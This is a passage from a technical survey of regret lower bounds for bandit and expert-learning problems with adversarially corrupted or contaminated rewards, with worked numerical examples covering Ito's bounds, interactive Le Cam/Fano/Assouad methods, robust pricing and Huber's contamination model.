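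The paper then uses a simulation instead of the divergence decomposition. In every round, the simulation draws a sign Zₜ with mean σε and shows the learner aZₜ when it takes action a. The learner can always recover Zₜ, so both actions are equally informative, and its whole history is a function of the signs and its own coin tosses. Processing data in this way cannot increase total variation, so the paper only needs to compare m independent signs of mean ε with m independent signs of mean −ε. Using the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative difference between two distributions, it finds a total variation distance of at most 0.128, though it uses only the fact that the distance is below ½.

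In each of the m rounds, the probabilities of a wrong action for the two values of σ therefore sum to at least ½. Each wrong action costs 2ε in corrupted loss. The regrets sum to at least εm = √m/8, so one of them is at least √m/16. Since m is at least the smaller of T and C/Δ, the theorem gives

regret ≥ (1/16) × min(√T, √(C/Δ)).

With T = 10,000, Δ = 0.2 and C = 1,000, C/Δ is 5,000 and the bound is √5,000/16, or about 4.4.

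The construction supports a stronger bound than √m/16. Here 2C/Δ is 10,000, so the adversary can shrink the gap for the entire game, and √m/16 is 6.25. The observed gap is 0.0025, and the total corruption is 987.5. Using the distance of 0.128 instead of ½ raises the bound to about 10.9. The observed gap is also smaller than it needs to be. If it were 0.01, the divergence over 10,000 rounds would be about 0.5, Pinsker's inequality would bound the distance by about ½, and the regret on one instance would be at least about 25. All three regret bounds grow at the same rate in T and C/Δ.

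Without corruption, each loss adds about 0.02 to the divergence, which reaches 200 over 10,000 rounds, so the learner would identify the better action almost at once. With corruption and the paper's ε, the divergence per round is about 6,400 times smaller, and the total is 1/32. The same calculation works without an adversary if the game is short enough. The paper applies it to about 1/(16Δ²) uncorrupted rounds and obtains a regret lower bound of 1/(128Δ) for any Δ up to 1/8.

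### Why the bound grows with the square root of C

In this construction, the learner chooses the wrong action in at least 43.5% of the m rounds on the worse instance. This count depends only on what the learner observes, not on how much regret each wrong action adds. A wrong action adds the observed gap of 1/(4√m) to corrupted regret and Δ to clean regret. The table keeps Δ at 0.2 and sets T to 2C/Δ.

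| Budget C | Rounds | Wrong actions, at least | Observed gap | Corrupted regret, at least | Clean regret, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,500 | 1,090 | 0.005 | 5.4 | 218 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,360 | 0.0025 | 10.9 | 872 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 17,440 | 0.00125 | 21.8 | 3,488 |

Quadrupling the budget quadruples the number of wrong actions. But the corrupted gap must be half as large to stay hidden for four times as long, so corrupted regret only doubles. Clean regret quadruples, because the true gap stays at 0.2. The same adversary, data and mistakes can therefore give a bound in √C for corrupted regret and a bound in C for clean regret.

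### More than two arms

With K arms, the noise hides a small gap for longer, and the divergence decomposition quantifies this. As in the hidden-arm construction, the argument starts from a reference run, but here every arm in that run is a fair coin. On instance i, arm i has an observed mean of 1/2 + g and the others are fair coins. Only pulls of arm i distinguish instance i from the reference run, and each contributes about 2g² to the divergence. The expected pull counts in the reference run sum to n, so the average divergence over the K instances is about 2g²n/K.

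If n = K/(4g²), the average divergence is ½, and by Pinsker's inequality the average total variation distance is at most ½. On average, the good arm's share of pulls therefore exceeds its share in the reference run by at most ½. With ten arms, the average share is at most 10% + 50% = 60%, so the regret is at least 0.4 × g × n = K/(10g). A gap of g thus stays hidden for on the order of K/g² rounds and causes regret of order K/g.

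Ito combines a bound of this kind, K/(32g) from Auer and colleagues, with a corruption budget C. The adversary raises the best arm's mean loss until the gap is g and leaves the other arms alone. This uses less than Δ per round, so the budget lasts at least C/Δ rounds. (Moving both arms towards each other, as in the linear bandit, would make it last twice as long.) Noise hides a gap of g for about K/g² rounds, so the adversary sets K/g² equal to C/Δ. This gives g = √(KΔ/C) and regret of order K/g = √(CK/Δ).

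Ito's proof has four cases, depending on whether the noise, the budget or the horizon sets the limit. Three of them follow, for ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a horizon of 100,000 rounds, with constants omitted.

| Budget C | Observed gap | Rounds | Regret, order | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 1,000 | K/Δ = 100 | noise alone |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 10,000 | √(CK/Δ) = 316 | budget |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | √(KT) = 1,000 | horizon |

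With a budget below K/Δ = 100, the adversary can't hide the gap for longer than the noise already does, so Ito doesn't corrupt the losses. In the fourth case, the horizon is shorter than K/Δ² = 1,000 rounds. The proof then uses an instance with a larger gap, √(K/T), and again obtains √(KT) without corruption.

For prediction with expert advice, the same four cases hold with log K in place of K. Ito also proves that the Hedge algorithm, which weights each expert by the exponential of its past losses, attains the resulting rate up to a constant when its learning rate falls like 1/√t. Its corrupted regret is at most

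33 + 100 log(K)/Δ + 10√(C log(K)/Δ),

and it does not need to know C or Δ. Both this bound and the known one for bandits have the form R + √(CR), where R is the regret guarantee without corruption. Ito asks whether other problems, linear bandits among them, allow guarantees of this form.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* gives a partly negative answer. In a linear bandit, the natural candidate for R is c\* log T, where c\* measures the least regret a learner must incur to tell the best action from the others. It can be far smaller than 1/Δ. With the actions −1 and 1 it is zero, because the better action reveals as much about the sign as the worse one. The paper adds a third action, whose loss depends on a separate coordinate, and c\* becomes 4/(1 + Δ), which never exceeds 4. The adversary can still shrink the gap between the first two actions, so the lower bound of order √(C/Δ)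 holds for the same instances. As Δ falls, this bound grows without limit, while √(c\*C) stays below 2√C.

Because R contains an extra factor of log T, √(CR) exceeds √(C/Δ) for a long enough horizon, even when c\* is small. The paper shows that a guarantee of this form would then need an additional constant that grows exponentially in 1/Δ. With only two actions, c\* is zero and no finite constant suffices.

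The paper's algorithm for finite action sets has a corruption term of order √(C d log K) × Δ^(−129/256), while the lower bound scales as Δ^(−1/2). The two powers of Δ differ by a factor of Δ^(−1/256), which is only 1.03 at Δ = 0.001, although the upper bound also contains the dimension d and the number of actions K.

With infinitely many actions, even regret of order √C can be unattainable. An instance is sharp if every action's gap is at least a fixed multiple of its distance from the best action. On one fixed two-dimensional instance that is not sharp, the paper proves a lower bound of order min(C^(4/3)/T^(1/3), T^(1/3)). When C is of order √T, this bound is of order C^(2/3). For example, with a million rounds and C = 1,000, the expression equals 100, while √C is about 32. On sharp instances, the paper's second algorithm achieves √C up to a logarithm of C, with a coefficient that depends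 on the instance.

### Le Cam, Fano and Assouad with interaction

Statisticians have three standard methods for proving lower bounds. Le Cam's method compares two hypotheses, as the constructions with A and B do. Fano's method uses many hypotheses and compares the information in the data with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Assouad's method places hypotheses at the corners of a hypercube and treats each coordinate as a separate two-hypothesis problem. All three were designed for samples that don't depend on the statistician's actions, but a bandit learner chooses which data to collect, so the amount of information it gets depends on its algorithm.

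Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, derive all three from one theorem that allows for interaction. It draws an instance at random and compares the learner's real history with "ghost data", a history from a reference distribution that has nothing to do with the instance. Let ρ be the probability that the ghost history has regret below some threshold on the random instance. In its total variation form, the theorem says that

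P(regret ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − ρ − (average distance between the real and ghost histories).

The theorem also holds for KL divergence and other divergences in the same family. It doesn't require regret to be defined by the reward distributions the learner observes, so an "instance" can include an adversary, and regret can be measured on the uncorrupted rewards.

The theorem applies to the hidden-arm construction with ten arms, 500 rounds and C = 100. The ghost history is the reference run in which every reward is 0. Regret below 400 means the learner pulled the good arm more than 100 times. At most four arms can have more than 100 pulls in 500 rounds, so ρ is at most 0.4. The real run is identical to the ghost run until the 101st pull of the good arm, so both reach that pull with the same probability. The learner therefore has regret of at least 400 with probability at least 0.6. Its average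 regret over the ten instances is at least 240, compared with the lower bound of 200 from Markov's inequality.

Fano's method explains the factor log K in Ito's bound for experts. A learner that sees every expert's loss gathers the same data whatever it chooses, so the classical version applies. Let one of 1,000 experts have a mean loss of 1/2 − g and the others 1/2. Each round provides at most about 2g² nats of information, and identifying one expert among 1,000 takes about ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. After ln(1,000)/(4g²) rounds, or about 17,000 for g = 0.01, the learner has at most half of this, and Fano's inequality gives an error probability of at least 0.4. In the bandit problem, the learner sees only one arm per round, so it needs on the order of K/g² rounds rather than log(K)/g².

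Assouad's method can add a factor of √d to the bound, where d is the dimension. Suppose each action is a list of d signs, and its mean loss is its inner product with a vector whose coordinates are Δ/2 or −Δ/2. Each wrong sign then raises the mean loss by Δ. The adversary shrinks every coordinate to ε in absolute value. This changes some action's mean loss by d(Δ/2 − ε), so the budget C lasts only about m = 2C/(dΔ) rounds, a factor of d less than before. But the learner now has d signs to find, and the divergence between two instances that differ in one sign is only about 2ε² per round. With ε = 1/(2√m), the learner gets each sign wrong at least a quarter of the time, averaged over all the instances. The total regret on corrupted losses is then about d√m/4, which is of order √(dC/Δ). For d = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, this is about 110, compared with 35 for a single sign.

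Bounds based on two instances miss such factors. The Decision-Estimation Coefficient, introduced by Foster and colleagues, is a general measure of how hard it is to explore. The learner picks a distribution over decisions, and an opponent picks the worst instance whose feedback under those decisions is close to that of a reference model. Chen and colleagues note that lower bounds from this coefficient extend Le Cam's method, but not those of Fano or Assouad. In uncorrupted linear bandits, the coefficient gives a lower bound of d/ε² rounds to come within ε of the best action, while the true number is of order d²/ε². Chen and colleagues close part of this gap with a second measure, the fractional covering number, which reflects how hard it is to guess a near-optimal decision.

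The basic version of this framework assumes one fixed model, so it does not cover an adversary that changes its behaviour during the game. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) lets the environment vary from round to round within a constraint, and models corruption by requiring the environment to stay close to a true model. Its hybrid version of the coefficient gives lower and upper bounds both for learners that minimise regret and for learners that only have to output a good decision at the end.

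## Instances chosen from the learner's behaviour

A learner with low regret on uncorrupted data rarely tries an arm that looks worse. An adversary can exploit this by choosing a second instance in which that arm is the best, since it then has to alter only the few rewards the learner sees from it. These lower bounds apply only to learners that have low regret without corruption, and the lower that regret is, the less corruption the adversary needs.

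### A noiseless linear bandit

Bogunovic and colleagues give the simplest example, a linear bandit with two arms and no noise. The arms have features (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/4), and the parameter is θ = (1/2, 1/2). The rewards are 1/4 and 1/8, so arm 2 has a gap of 1/8. A learner whose regret on this clean instance is at most R pulls arm 2 at most 8R times.

The second instance should leave arm 1's reward at 1/4 and raise arm 2's to 3/8, so that arm 2 is best by the same margin. With the same features, this requires θ = (1/2, 3/2), whose length of 1.58 exceeds the paper's limit of 1. Bogunovic and colleagues instead keep θ and change arm 2's feature to (0, 3/4). But the learner knows the features before it plays, so it could behave differently on the two instances from the first round. Using the features (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) on both instances repairs the example. The parameters (1/2, 1/4) and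 (1/2, 3/4) then produce the same rewards as before, and their lengths, 0.56 and 0.90, are within the limit.

On the second instance, a strong adversary lowers arm 2's reward from 3/8 to 1/8 whenever the learner pulls it. Each pull uses 1/4 of a unit of corruption, so 8R pulls use 2R. If the adversary has a budget of 2R, the learner sees exactly what it would see on the first instance, and with the same coin tosses it makes the same pulls. It therefore pulls arm 1, the worse arm on the second instance, in at least T − 8R rounds, and its regret is at least (T − 8R)/8. If the bound R on clean regret holds with probability 1 − δ, this lower bound holds with probability 1 − δ too.

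The table gives the figures for a million rounds, in which always pulling the worse arm would lose 125,000.

| Clean regret R, at most | Pulls of arm 2, at most | Budget 2R | Regret under attack, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 200 | 124,900 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 124,000 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 115,000 |

The corruption budget doesn't depend on the gap. If the gap is Δ in both instances, the learner pulls arm 2 at most R/Δ times, and hiding that arm's true reward takes 2Δ of corruption per pull, so the total is again at most 2R.

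Many regret bounds for corrupted bandits are the sum of a clean regret and a term f(C), where C is the corruption budget. If the clean regret is of order √T, the best possible worst-case rate, then a budget of order √T forces regret of order T. At that budget, f(C) must therefore be about C², up to logarithms. Bogunovic and colleagues' algorithm for unknown budgets has an extra term of order C², which their algorithm for known budgets does not have.

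He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, achieve regret of order d√T for every unknown budget up to √T, again up to logarithms. Running an algorithm for known budgets, with regret of order d√T + dC, as if C were √T gives this rate. Above √T, regret linear in T is unavoidable for learners with near-optimal clean regret. He and colleagues note that a learner with worse clean regret, for instance of order T^0.75, may still keep its regret sublinear at such budgets. Running the same algorithm as if C were T^0.75 does this. The learner loses more on clean data because it tries the worse-looking arms more often, so the adversary has more rewards to hide.

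### Intervals that triple in length

A weak adversary has to alter rewards in every round to maintain this disguise, so a budget of 2,000 would last only 8,000 rounds. But it can stop then and still benefit if the learner no longer chooses the arm.

The argument comes from *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016), which applied it to fully adversarial rewards. Lykouris and colleagues adapted it to a corruption budget. They consider two Bernoulli arms and a learner whose clean regret is at most c × log(T)/Δ for every gap Δ, where c is a constant and the logarithm is natural.

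1. On the clean instance A, the arms have means 1/2 − Δ and 1/2, with Δ at most 1/6. The learner pulls arm 1 at most c × log(T)/Δ² times on average.
2. Divide the rounds between T^ε and T^ε′ into intervals, each of which ends at three times the round where it starts. There are about (ε′ − ε) × log(T)/log 3 of them.
3. The number of intervals and the number of pulls both grow like log T. At least one interval, from round C to round 3C, therefore contains on average no more than m = c × log 3/((ε′ − ε)Δ²) pulls of arm 1, and m does not depend on T.
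4. On instance B, arm 1 has a true mean of 1/2 + Δ and is the best arm. For the first C rounds the adversary makes its mean look like 1/2 − Δ, and then it stops.

Since no reward changes by more than 1, the corruption stays within C on every run. The learner sees the same data on A and B until round C. After that, arm 1's rewards have different distributions on the two instances, but the learner rarely observes them on A.

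Suppose that T is 10¹², Δ is 1/6 and c is 1/2, and that the intervals cover the rounds from T^(1/4) to T^(3/4), or from a thousand to a billion. On A, the learner pulls arm 1 about 500 times on average over the whole game. There are about 12 intervals, so at least one of them contains about 40 pulls or fewer on average.

If the learner also neglects arm 1 in this interval on B, its regret is of order C. The table, which leaves out noise, shows a run with C = 6,000 and Δ = 1/6 in which the learner pulls only arm 2 until round 18,000.

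| Rounds | Regret on corrupted rewards | Regret on clean rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6,001 to 18,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Later rounds, at least | 0 | 0 |
| Total, at least | 1,000 | 3,000 |

In the first 6,000 rounds, the corrupted rewards are higher for arm 2 than for arm 1, so the learner gains 1,000 in corrupted reward by pulling arm 2. The later loss outweighs this gain only if the interval is longer than all the rounds before it. If each interval only doubled, the gain and the loss would cancel. With tripling, the total is about ΔC, and Lykouris and colleagues still get about 0.8ΔC after allowing for noise.

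The attack matters for corrupted regret, because no learner can avoid regret of order C on clean rewards. The attack shows that a learner with logarithmic clean regret can't match Exp3's √T regret on every run.

### How constant is the constant probability?

The remaining step is to show that the learner neglects arm 1 on B as well as on A. By Markov's inequality, the learner on A pulls arm 1 at most 2m times in the interval with probability at least 1/2. Lykouris and colleagues then compare the probabilities of the rewards it sees. A reward of 0 from arm 1 has probability 1/2 + Δ on A and 1/2 − Δ on B, while a reward of 1 is more likely on B. Each pull therefore reduces the probability of a history, going from A to B, by at most the factor (1/2 − Δ)/(1/2 + Δ). So on B,

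P(at most 2m pulls in the interval) ≥ ½ × [(1/2 − Δ)/(1/2 + Δ)]^(2m).

For Δ = 1/6 the factor is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. With m = 40, the lower bound on the probability is ½ × 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. This bound is constant in T, but nobody would ever observe an event with that probability.

The example is close to the most favourable case for the proof. The classical lower bound of Lai and Robbins implies that no learner can have c below 1/2 for all gaps, and doubling c roughly squares the factor. A smaller gap also makes the bound worse, because m grows like 1/Δ² while the factor per pull approaches 1 more slowly.

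The original bound is so small in large part because the proof treats every pull as if it returned a 0, the outcome that counts most strongly against B. On A a third of the rewards are 1s, so the KL divergence per pull is only (1/3) × ln 2 ≈ 0.23, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in the worst case. An average of forty pulls then gives a divergence of about 9.2. If C is large, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality shows that on B the learner pulls arm 1 at most C/10 times in the interval with probability about ½ × exp(−9.2), or one in 20,000. The regret in such a run is still of order C. This probability is also small, but it is about 10²⁰ times the original bound and doesn't get smaller as the gap shrinks.

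In a second theorem, Lykouris and colleagues allow the learner a clean regret of order log^(1+α)(T)/Δ, where α is below 1. The quietest interval may then contain on the order of log^α T pulls, and the probability of missing the switch falls like exp(−constant × log^α T). Because this probability falls more slowly than any power of 1/T, the expected positive part of the corrupted regret, which counts a run with negative regret as zero, is still at least of order T^(ε−δ) for every δ > 0.

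The argument fails at α = 1. A learner with clean regret of order log² T can pull the worse-looking arm on the order of log T times in every interval, which is enough to detect a switch with an error probability of 1/T. An algorithm that Bubeck and Slivkins published in 2012 shows that the lower bound itself also fails at α = 1. Auer and Chiang report that the algorithm combines clean regret of order log² T with regret of order √T, up to logarithms, on fully adversarial rewards with high probability.

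### Large regret on some runs and small regret on average

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm has logarithmic clean regret, and its average corrupted regret grows only like √C. Lykouris and colleagues prove that such a learner has corrupted regret of order C with a probability that doesn't vanish. If corrupted regret could never be negative, its average would also be of order C, and the two results would contradict each other.

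Corrupted regret can be negative under the same attack. With C = 6,000 and Δ = 1/6, suppose the learner notices the switch soon after round 6,000 and pulls arm 1 from then on. It gained 1,000 by pulling arm 2 while arm 2 looked better, and it loses almost nothing afterwards. Its corrupted regret is therefore about −1,000, and it does better than it would have by pulling either arm throughout.

Now suppose it notices the switch promptly on 90% of runs, and on the other 10% only at round 18,000.

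| | Notices promptly | Notices at round 18,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 90% | 10% | |
| Corrupted regret | −1,000 | 1,000 | −800 |
| Positive part of corrupted regret | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Clean regret | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |

In one run in ten, corrupted regret is proportional to C, but the average over all runs is far below zero. This is consistent with both an upper bound of order √C on the average and a lower bound of order C on the positive part. Clean regret is never negative, so no runs offset the ones with large regret.

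Such upper bounds average the learner's regret against a single arm that stays the same across all runs. Papers on adversarial bandits call this average the pseudo-regret, and use "expected regret" only for the average regret against the best arm in each run, which may differ between runs. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) points out that the expected regret is never smaller than the pseudo-regret, so an upper bound on the pseudo-regret does not imply one on the expected regret. The two are equal for an oblivious adversary.

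Auer and Chiang construct an adversary that reacts to the learner and separates the two. In their version, arm 1 always gives 1/2, and arm 2 has a mean of 3/8, which the adversary raises to 5/8 at the start of the quiet interval. If the learner pulls arm 2 more than a set number of times in that interval, the adversary immediately lowers the mean back to 3/8. A learner that notices the change therefore gains almost nothing from it, so no negative regret offsets the runs in which the learner misses the change.

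The expected regret against this adversary can be close to linear in the horizon, but the pseudo-regret stays small because no single arm beats the learner by much on average. Arm 2 is the best arm only on the runs where the learner misses the change. On the other runs, arm 2 is bad for almost the whole game, and a learner that avoids it does much better than arm 2. Auer and Chiang's algorithm has pseudo-regret of order log T on clean data and √(T log T) on adversarial rewards, which is possible only because pseudo-regret differs from expected regret.

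### Pricing with an unknown budget

Castiglioni and Stradi (2026), in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, choose an interval based on the learner's behaviour to show how not knowing the corruption budget increases regret. In the simplest version of their problem, every buyer values a product at the same unknown amount v between 0 and 1. The seller posts a price p in each round and learns only whether the buyer bought. The seller loses v − p if p is at most v, and loses v if p is higher. The adversary can misreport the outcome in up to C rounds, where C is the budget, but regret is calculated from the true sales.

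If the seller knows C, it can keep its regret to order C + log T. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (2026) treats the problem as a binary search in which some answers are wrong. The seller searches until it has an interval of width 1/T that contains v, then posts the lower end in every remaining round, which loses at most 1/T per round. For unknown C, Castiglioni and Stradi give a randomised algorithm with regret of order C + log² T with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Their lower bound shows that, at this level of confidence, no algorithm that doesn't know C can guarantee regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T.

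The proof compares an instance with v = 1/2 and no corruption to an instance with v = 1 and corruption. Prices up to 1/2 lead to a sale on both instances, so only a higher price can distinguish them. On the first instance, each higher price loses a sale worth 1/2. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that for every C the seller's regret is at most aC + b log² T with probability at least 1 − 1/T, where b is a small constant that depends on a.

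1. On the first instance C is 0, so the seller posts at most 2b log² T high prices, except with probability 1/T.
2. Divide the early part of the game into intervals that run from round s + 1 to round Ks, where K is a whole number of at least 4a + 5. There are on the order of log T intervals, so one of them has at most log(T)/(2 log 2K) high prices with probability close to 1/2.
3. On the second instance, the adversary attacks all of the first s rounds and a random s of the rounds in that interval, for a budget of C = 2s. In an attacked round it reports a sale only if the price was at most 1/2.
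4. If the random attacks happen to cover every high price in the interval, the seller sees the same outcomes on both instances and posts the same prices up to round Ks.

For a = 1, K is 9 and the interval has 8s rounds. The adversary attacks one in eight rounds, so it covers four high prices with probability about (1/8)⁴, or 1 in 4,096. In general, the proof shows that it covers all the high prices in the chosen interval with probability at least 1/√T. When it does, the seller posts low prices in at least 7.5s rounds and loses at least 1/2 in each, so the regret is at least 3.75s. Under the assumed guarantee, regret is at most 3s, because aC is 2s and the construction ensures that b log² T is at most s. The guarantee therefore fails with probability about 1/(2√T), which is more than the permitted 1/T.

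The adversary fixes all its attacks before the game starts, so it has to guess when the seller will test a high price. The result therefore depends on the confidence level, since a guess that succeeds with probability 1/√T is enough to violate a guarantee that may fail with probability at most 1/T. At a fixed confidence such as 99%, the guess would have to succeed with a fixed probability, and the interval could contain only a bounded number of high prices. The same argument would then rule out only additive terms that grow more slowly than log T.

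As with the tripling intervals, the result concerns the rate of growth, and the constants are small. For a = 1, b is about 0.005, so b log² T is less than 4 even when T = 10¹².

A strong adversary sees the price before deciding whether to attack, so it would not have to guess. A seller with clean regret R posts at most 2R high prices on the first instance, so a budget of 2R is enough to hide all of them on the second, where the seller then loses at least (T − 2R)/2. The same argument applies to the noiseless linear bandit, and here it rules out any useful guarantee for a seller with low clean regret and no knowledge of C. Castiglioni and Stradi's model allows a strong adversary only when the seller knows C.

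### When the learner knows the budget

A learner that knows C can adapt its behaviour on clean data to the budget, which affects the three arguments differently.

In the linear bandit, the adversary needs a budget of twice the learner's clean regret (its regret without corruption) to force linear regret. A learner that knows the budget C can therefore avoid linear regret under a strong adversary only if its clean regret on that instance exceeds C/2.

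The learner can avoid this penalty against a weak adversary by randomising. Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of active arm elimination. In each round, the slow copy chooses the arm with probability 1/C, and the fast copy chooses it otherwise. A weak adversary can't tell which copy will act, so on average at most one of its C units of corruption reaches the slow copy. When the slow copy discards an arm, the fast one discards it too. For two arms, clean regret remains of order log(T)/Δ, and regret under corruption is of order C log²(T)/Δ.

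For an unknown budget, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T copies, each half as likely to act as the one before. Regret again grows linearly in C, with extra logarithmic factors. The result that regret becomes linear in T at a budget of √T therefore depends on the strong adversary. Such an adversary could defeat the two-copy learner with only on the order of log(T)/Δ units of corruption, by lowering the best arm's reward on each pull until both copies discard the arm.

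Lykouris and colleagues state that their lower bound also holds if the corruption is either zero or a known level C. Their proof doesn't quite show this, because it fixes the learner first and then chooses C based on an interval in which that learner rarely pulls the worse-looking arm. A learner that knows C in advance can schedule on the order of log(T)/Δ² extra pulls of that arm between rounds C and 3C. These pulls are enough to detect a switch at round C, and they keep the learner's regret logarithmic when there is no corruption.

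A slightly weaker bound holds for a known budget. The adversary need not spend its whole budget, so it can look for a neglected interval that starts anywhere between C^(1−η) and C, for a small fixed η > 0. If C is a fixed power of T, this range still contains on the order of log T intervals, and the learner has to neglect at least one. Its corrupted regret is then at least of order C^(1−η), with a probability that doesn't depend on T. For T = 10¹², C = 10⁹ and η = 1/3, this bound is of order a million, whereas the original statement would give a billion.

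The pricing bound does not hold when the seller knows the budget, since regret of order C + log T is then achievable. Castiglioni and Stradi trace the failure to a step in their proof that needs the seller to post the same prices on both instances as long as it sees the same outcomes. But the budget is 0 on one instance and 2s on the other. A seller that knows the budget is 2s can accept the loss from testing high prices on the order of s times, far more often than it would on clean data, and the adversary can't hide the outcomes of that many tests.

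## Contamination bias from robust statistics

The adversaries in the earlier constructions have a total budget of corruption. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand bad data, usually assumes a fixed rate of corruption instead. In Huber's ε-contamination model, each observation comes from the clean law P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary unknown distribution H with probability ε, so the observed law is (1 − ε)P + εH. An estimate of the mean then keeps some error however much data there is. This error, called contamination bias, causes regret that grows linearly with T in a bandit.

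### When two clean laws look the same

Suppose an arm gives 1 with probability 0.55, and contamination replaces one reward in eleven, at random, with a 0. The learner sees a 1 with probability 10/11 × 0.55 = 0.5. If the arm's true mean is 0.45 and the replacements are 1s, the learner sees a 1 with probability 10/11 × 0.45 + 1/11, which is also 0.5, so the observed rewards have the same distribution in both cases.

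Contamination at rate ε can turn two clean laws P and Q into the same observed law exactly when their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). In the example, the distance is 0.1, and ε = 1/11 gives ε/(1 − ε) = 0.1, so 1/11 is the smallest rate that suffices.

To see why a larger distance is impossible, suppose that (1 − ε)P + εH equals (1 − ε)Q + εH′. Then for every event E,

(1 − ε) × [P(E) − Q(E)] = ε × [H′(E) − H(E)] ≤ ε.

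Dividing by 1 − ε bounds the difference in probability for every event, and therefore the distance.

For the converse, let p and q be the densities of P and Q, and let τ be their distance. The function (1 − ε) max(p, q) is the sum of (1 − ε)p and the excess of q over p scaled by 1 − ε. The unscaled excess has mass τ, so the function has total mass (1 − ε)(1 + τ). If τ = ε/(1 − ε), this total is 1 and the scaled excess has mass ε, so it can serve as the contamination of P. By the same argument, the scaled excess of p over q can serve as the contamination of Q, which gives the same distribution. If τ is smaller, the total is below 1, and both contaminations can add the missing mass at the same values.

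In this construction, contaminated rewards appear only where the other distribution has the higher density, not as extreme outliers that a learner could discard. For two Gaussian arms with standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.05, the contaminated rewards that best hide the difference between the arms average only 1.3 above the lower mean, where clean rewards are also common.

At ε = 1/2 the limit is 1, so contamination can make any two distributions look the same. Gupta and colleagues' swap is an example because, on average, half of the rewards the learner sees come from the other instance.

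### The modulus of continuity

The modulus of continuity ω(ε) is the largest difference in means between two distributions in a given class that are within total variation distance ε/(1 − ε) of each other. If two distributions with means ω(ε) apart produce the same data, any estimate is wrong by at least ω(ε)/2 for one of them, so the contamination bias is at least ω(ε)/2.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, define the modulus in this form for any measure of error and trace it to David Donoho and Richard Liu, who studied clean data in *Geometrizing Rates of Convergence, II* (1991). Donoho and Liu measured how far apart two laws are with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities, and considered pairs at a distance of 1/√n, too close for n observations to separate reliably. For a linear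 quantity such as the mean and a convex class of laws, they showed that the modulus at this distance gives the best achievable error up to constants. A companion paper, *Geometrizing Rates of Convergence, III*, used the modulus to bound the error in several density estimation problems, with upper and lower bounds within about 25% of each other.

Chen, Gao and Ren keep the distance fixed as n grows. For Gaussians with standard deviation σ, the clean-data modulus is about 2σ/√n, which is 0.02σ for 10,000 observations and 0.002σ for a million. With 1% contamination, the modulus is 0.025σ at both sample sizes. Their general lower bound is, up to a constant, the larger of this contamination modulus and the error without contamination, and more data reduces only the latter.

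### Three classes of rewards

For rewards between 0 and 1, the means of two laws differ by at most their total variation distance, and Bernoulli laws attain this bound. The modulus is therefore ε/(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) notes that contamination within this range moves a mean by at most ε, but that the contaminated mean may not exist if the contamination is unbounded.

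For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

ω(ε) = 2σ × Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

or about 2.5εσ for small ε. The median of the contaminated rewards has a bias of at most half this amount. It therefore attains the lower bound on the bias exactly, without needing to know ε.

If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ², contamination can hide a much larger difference in means than it can for Gaussians. Suppose arm P always gives 0, while arm Q gives σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Q has mean σ√ε and variance (1 − ε)σ². The total variation distance between the arms is ε, so contamination can make them look the same by replacing a fraction ε of P's rewards with σ/√ε and leaving Q's unchanged. With ε = 0.01, Q gives a reward of 10σ about once in a hundred pulls, and the means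 differ by 0.1σ, four times the 0.025σ for Gaussians.

The best pair in this class does twice as well. Let both laws give 0 with probability 1 − τ, and with the remaining probability τ let one give a large positive reward and the other an equally large negative one. With the largest rewards that the variance allows and τ = ε/(1 − ε), the means differ by

2σ × √(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

No pair can exceed this. Two laws at distance τ have a common part with mass 1 − τ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean of that part is within σ√(τ/(1 − τ)) of each law's mean. Substituting τ gives the same expression. The table shows the modulus for all three classes.

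| Contamination rate ε | Rewards in [0, 1] | Gaussian | Variance at most σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.025σ | 0.20σ |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.13σ | 0.47σ |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.64σ | 1.15σ |

The modulus is roughly ε times how far from its centre a clean distribution can place a fraction ε of its mass. This distance is at most 1 for rewards in [0, 1], a small multiple of σ for Gaussians of known variance, and of order σ/√ε when only the variance is known.

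Huber's estimator of the mean involves the same trade-off. It treats observations within β of the estimate as an ordinary average does, and limits the influence of those further away. With unlimited data, the error bound in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) is the sum of a contamination term of order βε and a term 2σ²/β for the genuine rare rewards that the estimator discounts. For symmetric distributions the second term is zero, so β can be a fixed multiple of σ and the error is of order εσ. For asymmetric distributions, choosing β = σ/√ε makes both terms of order σ√ε. At ε = 0.01 the bound is then about 0.41σ, while no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.10σ.

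### Linear regret in a bandit

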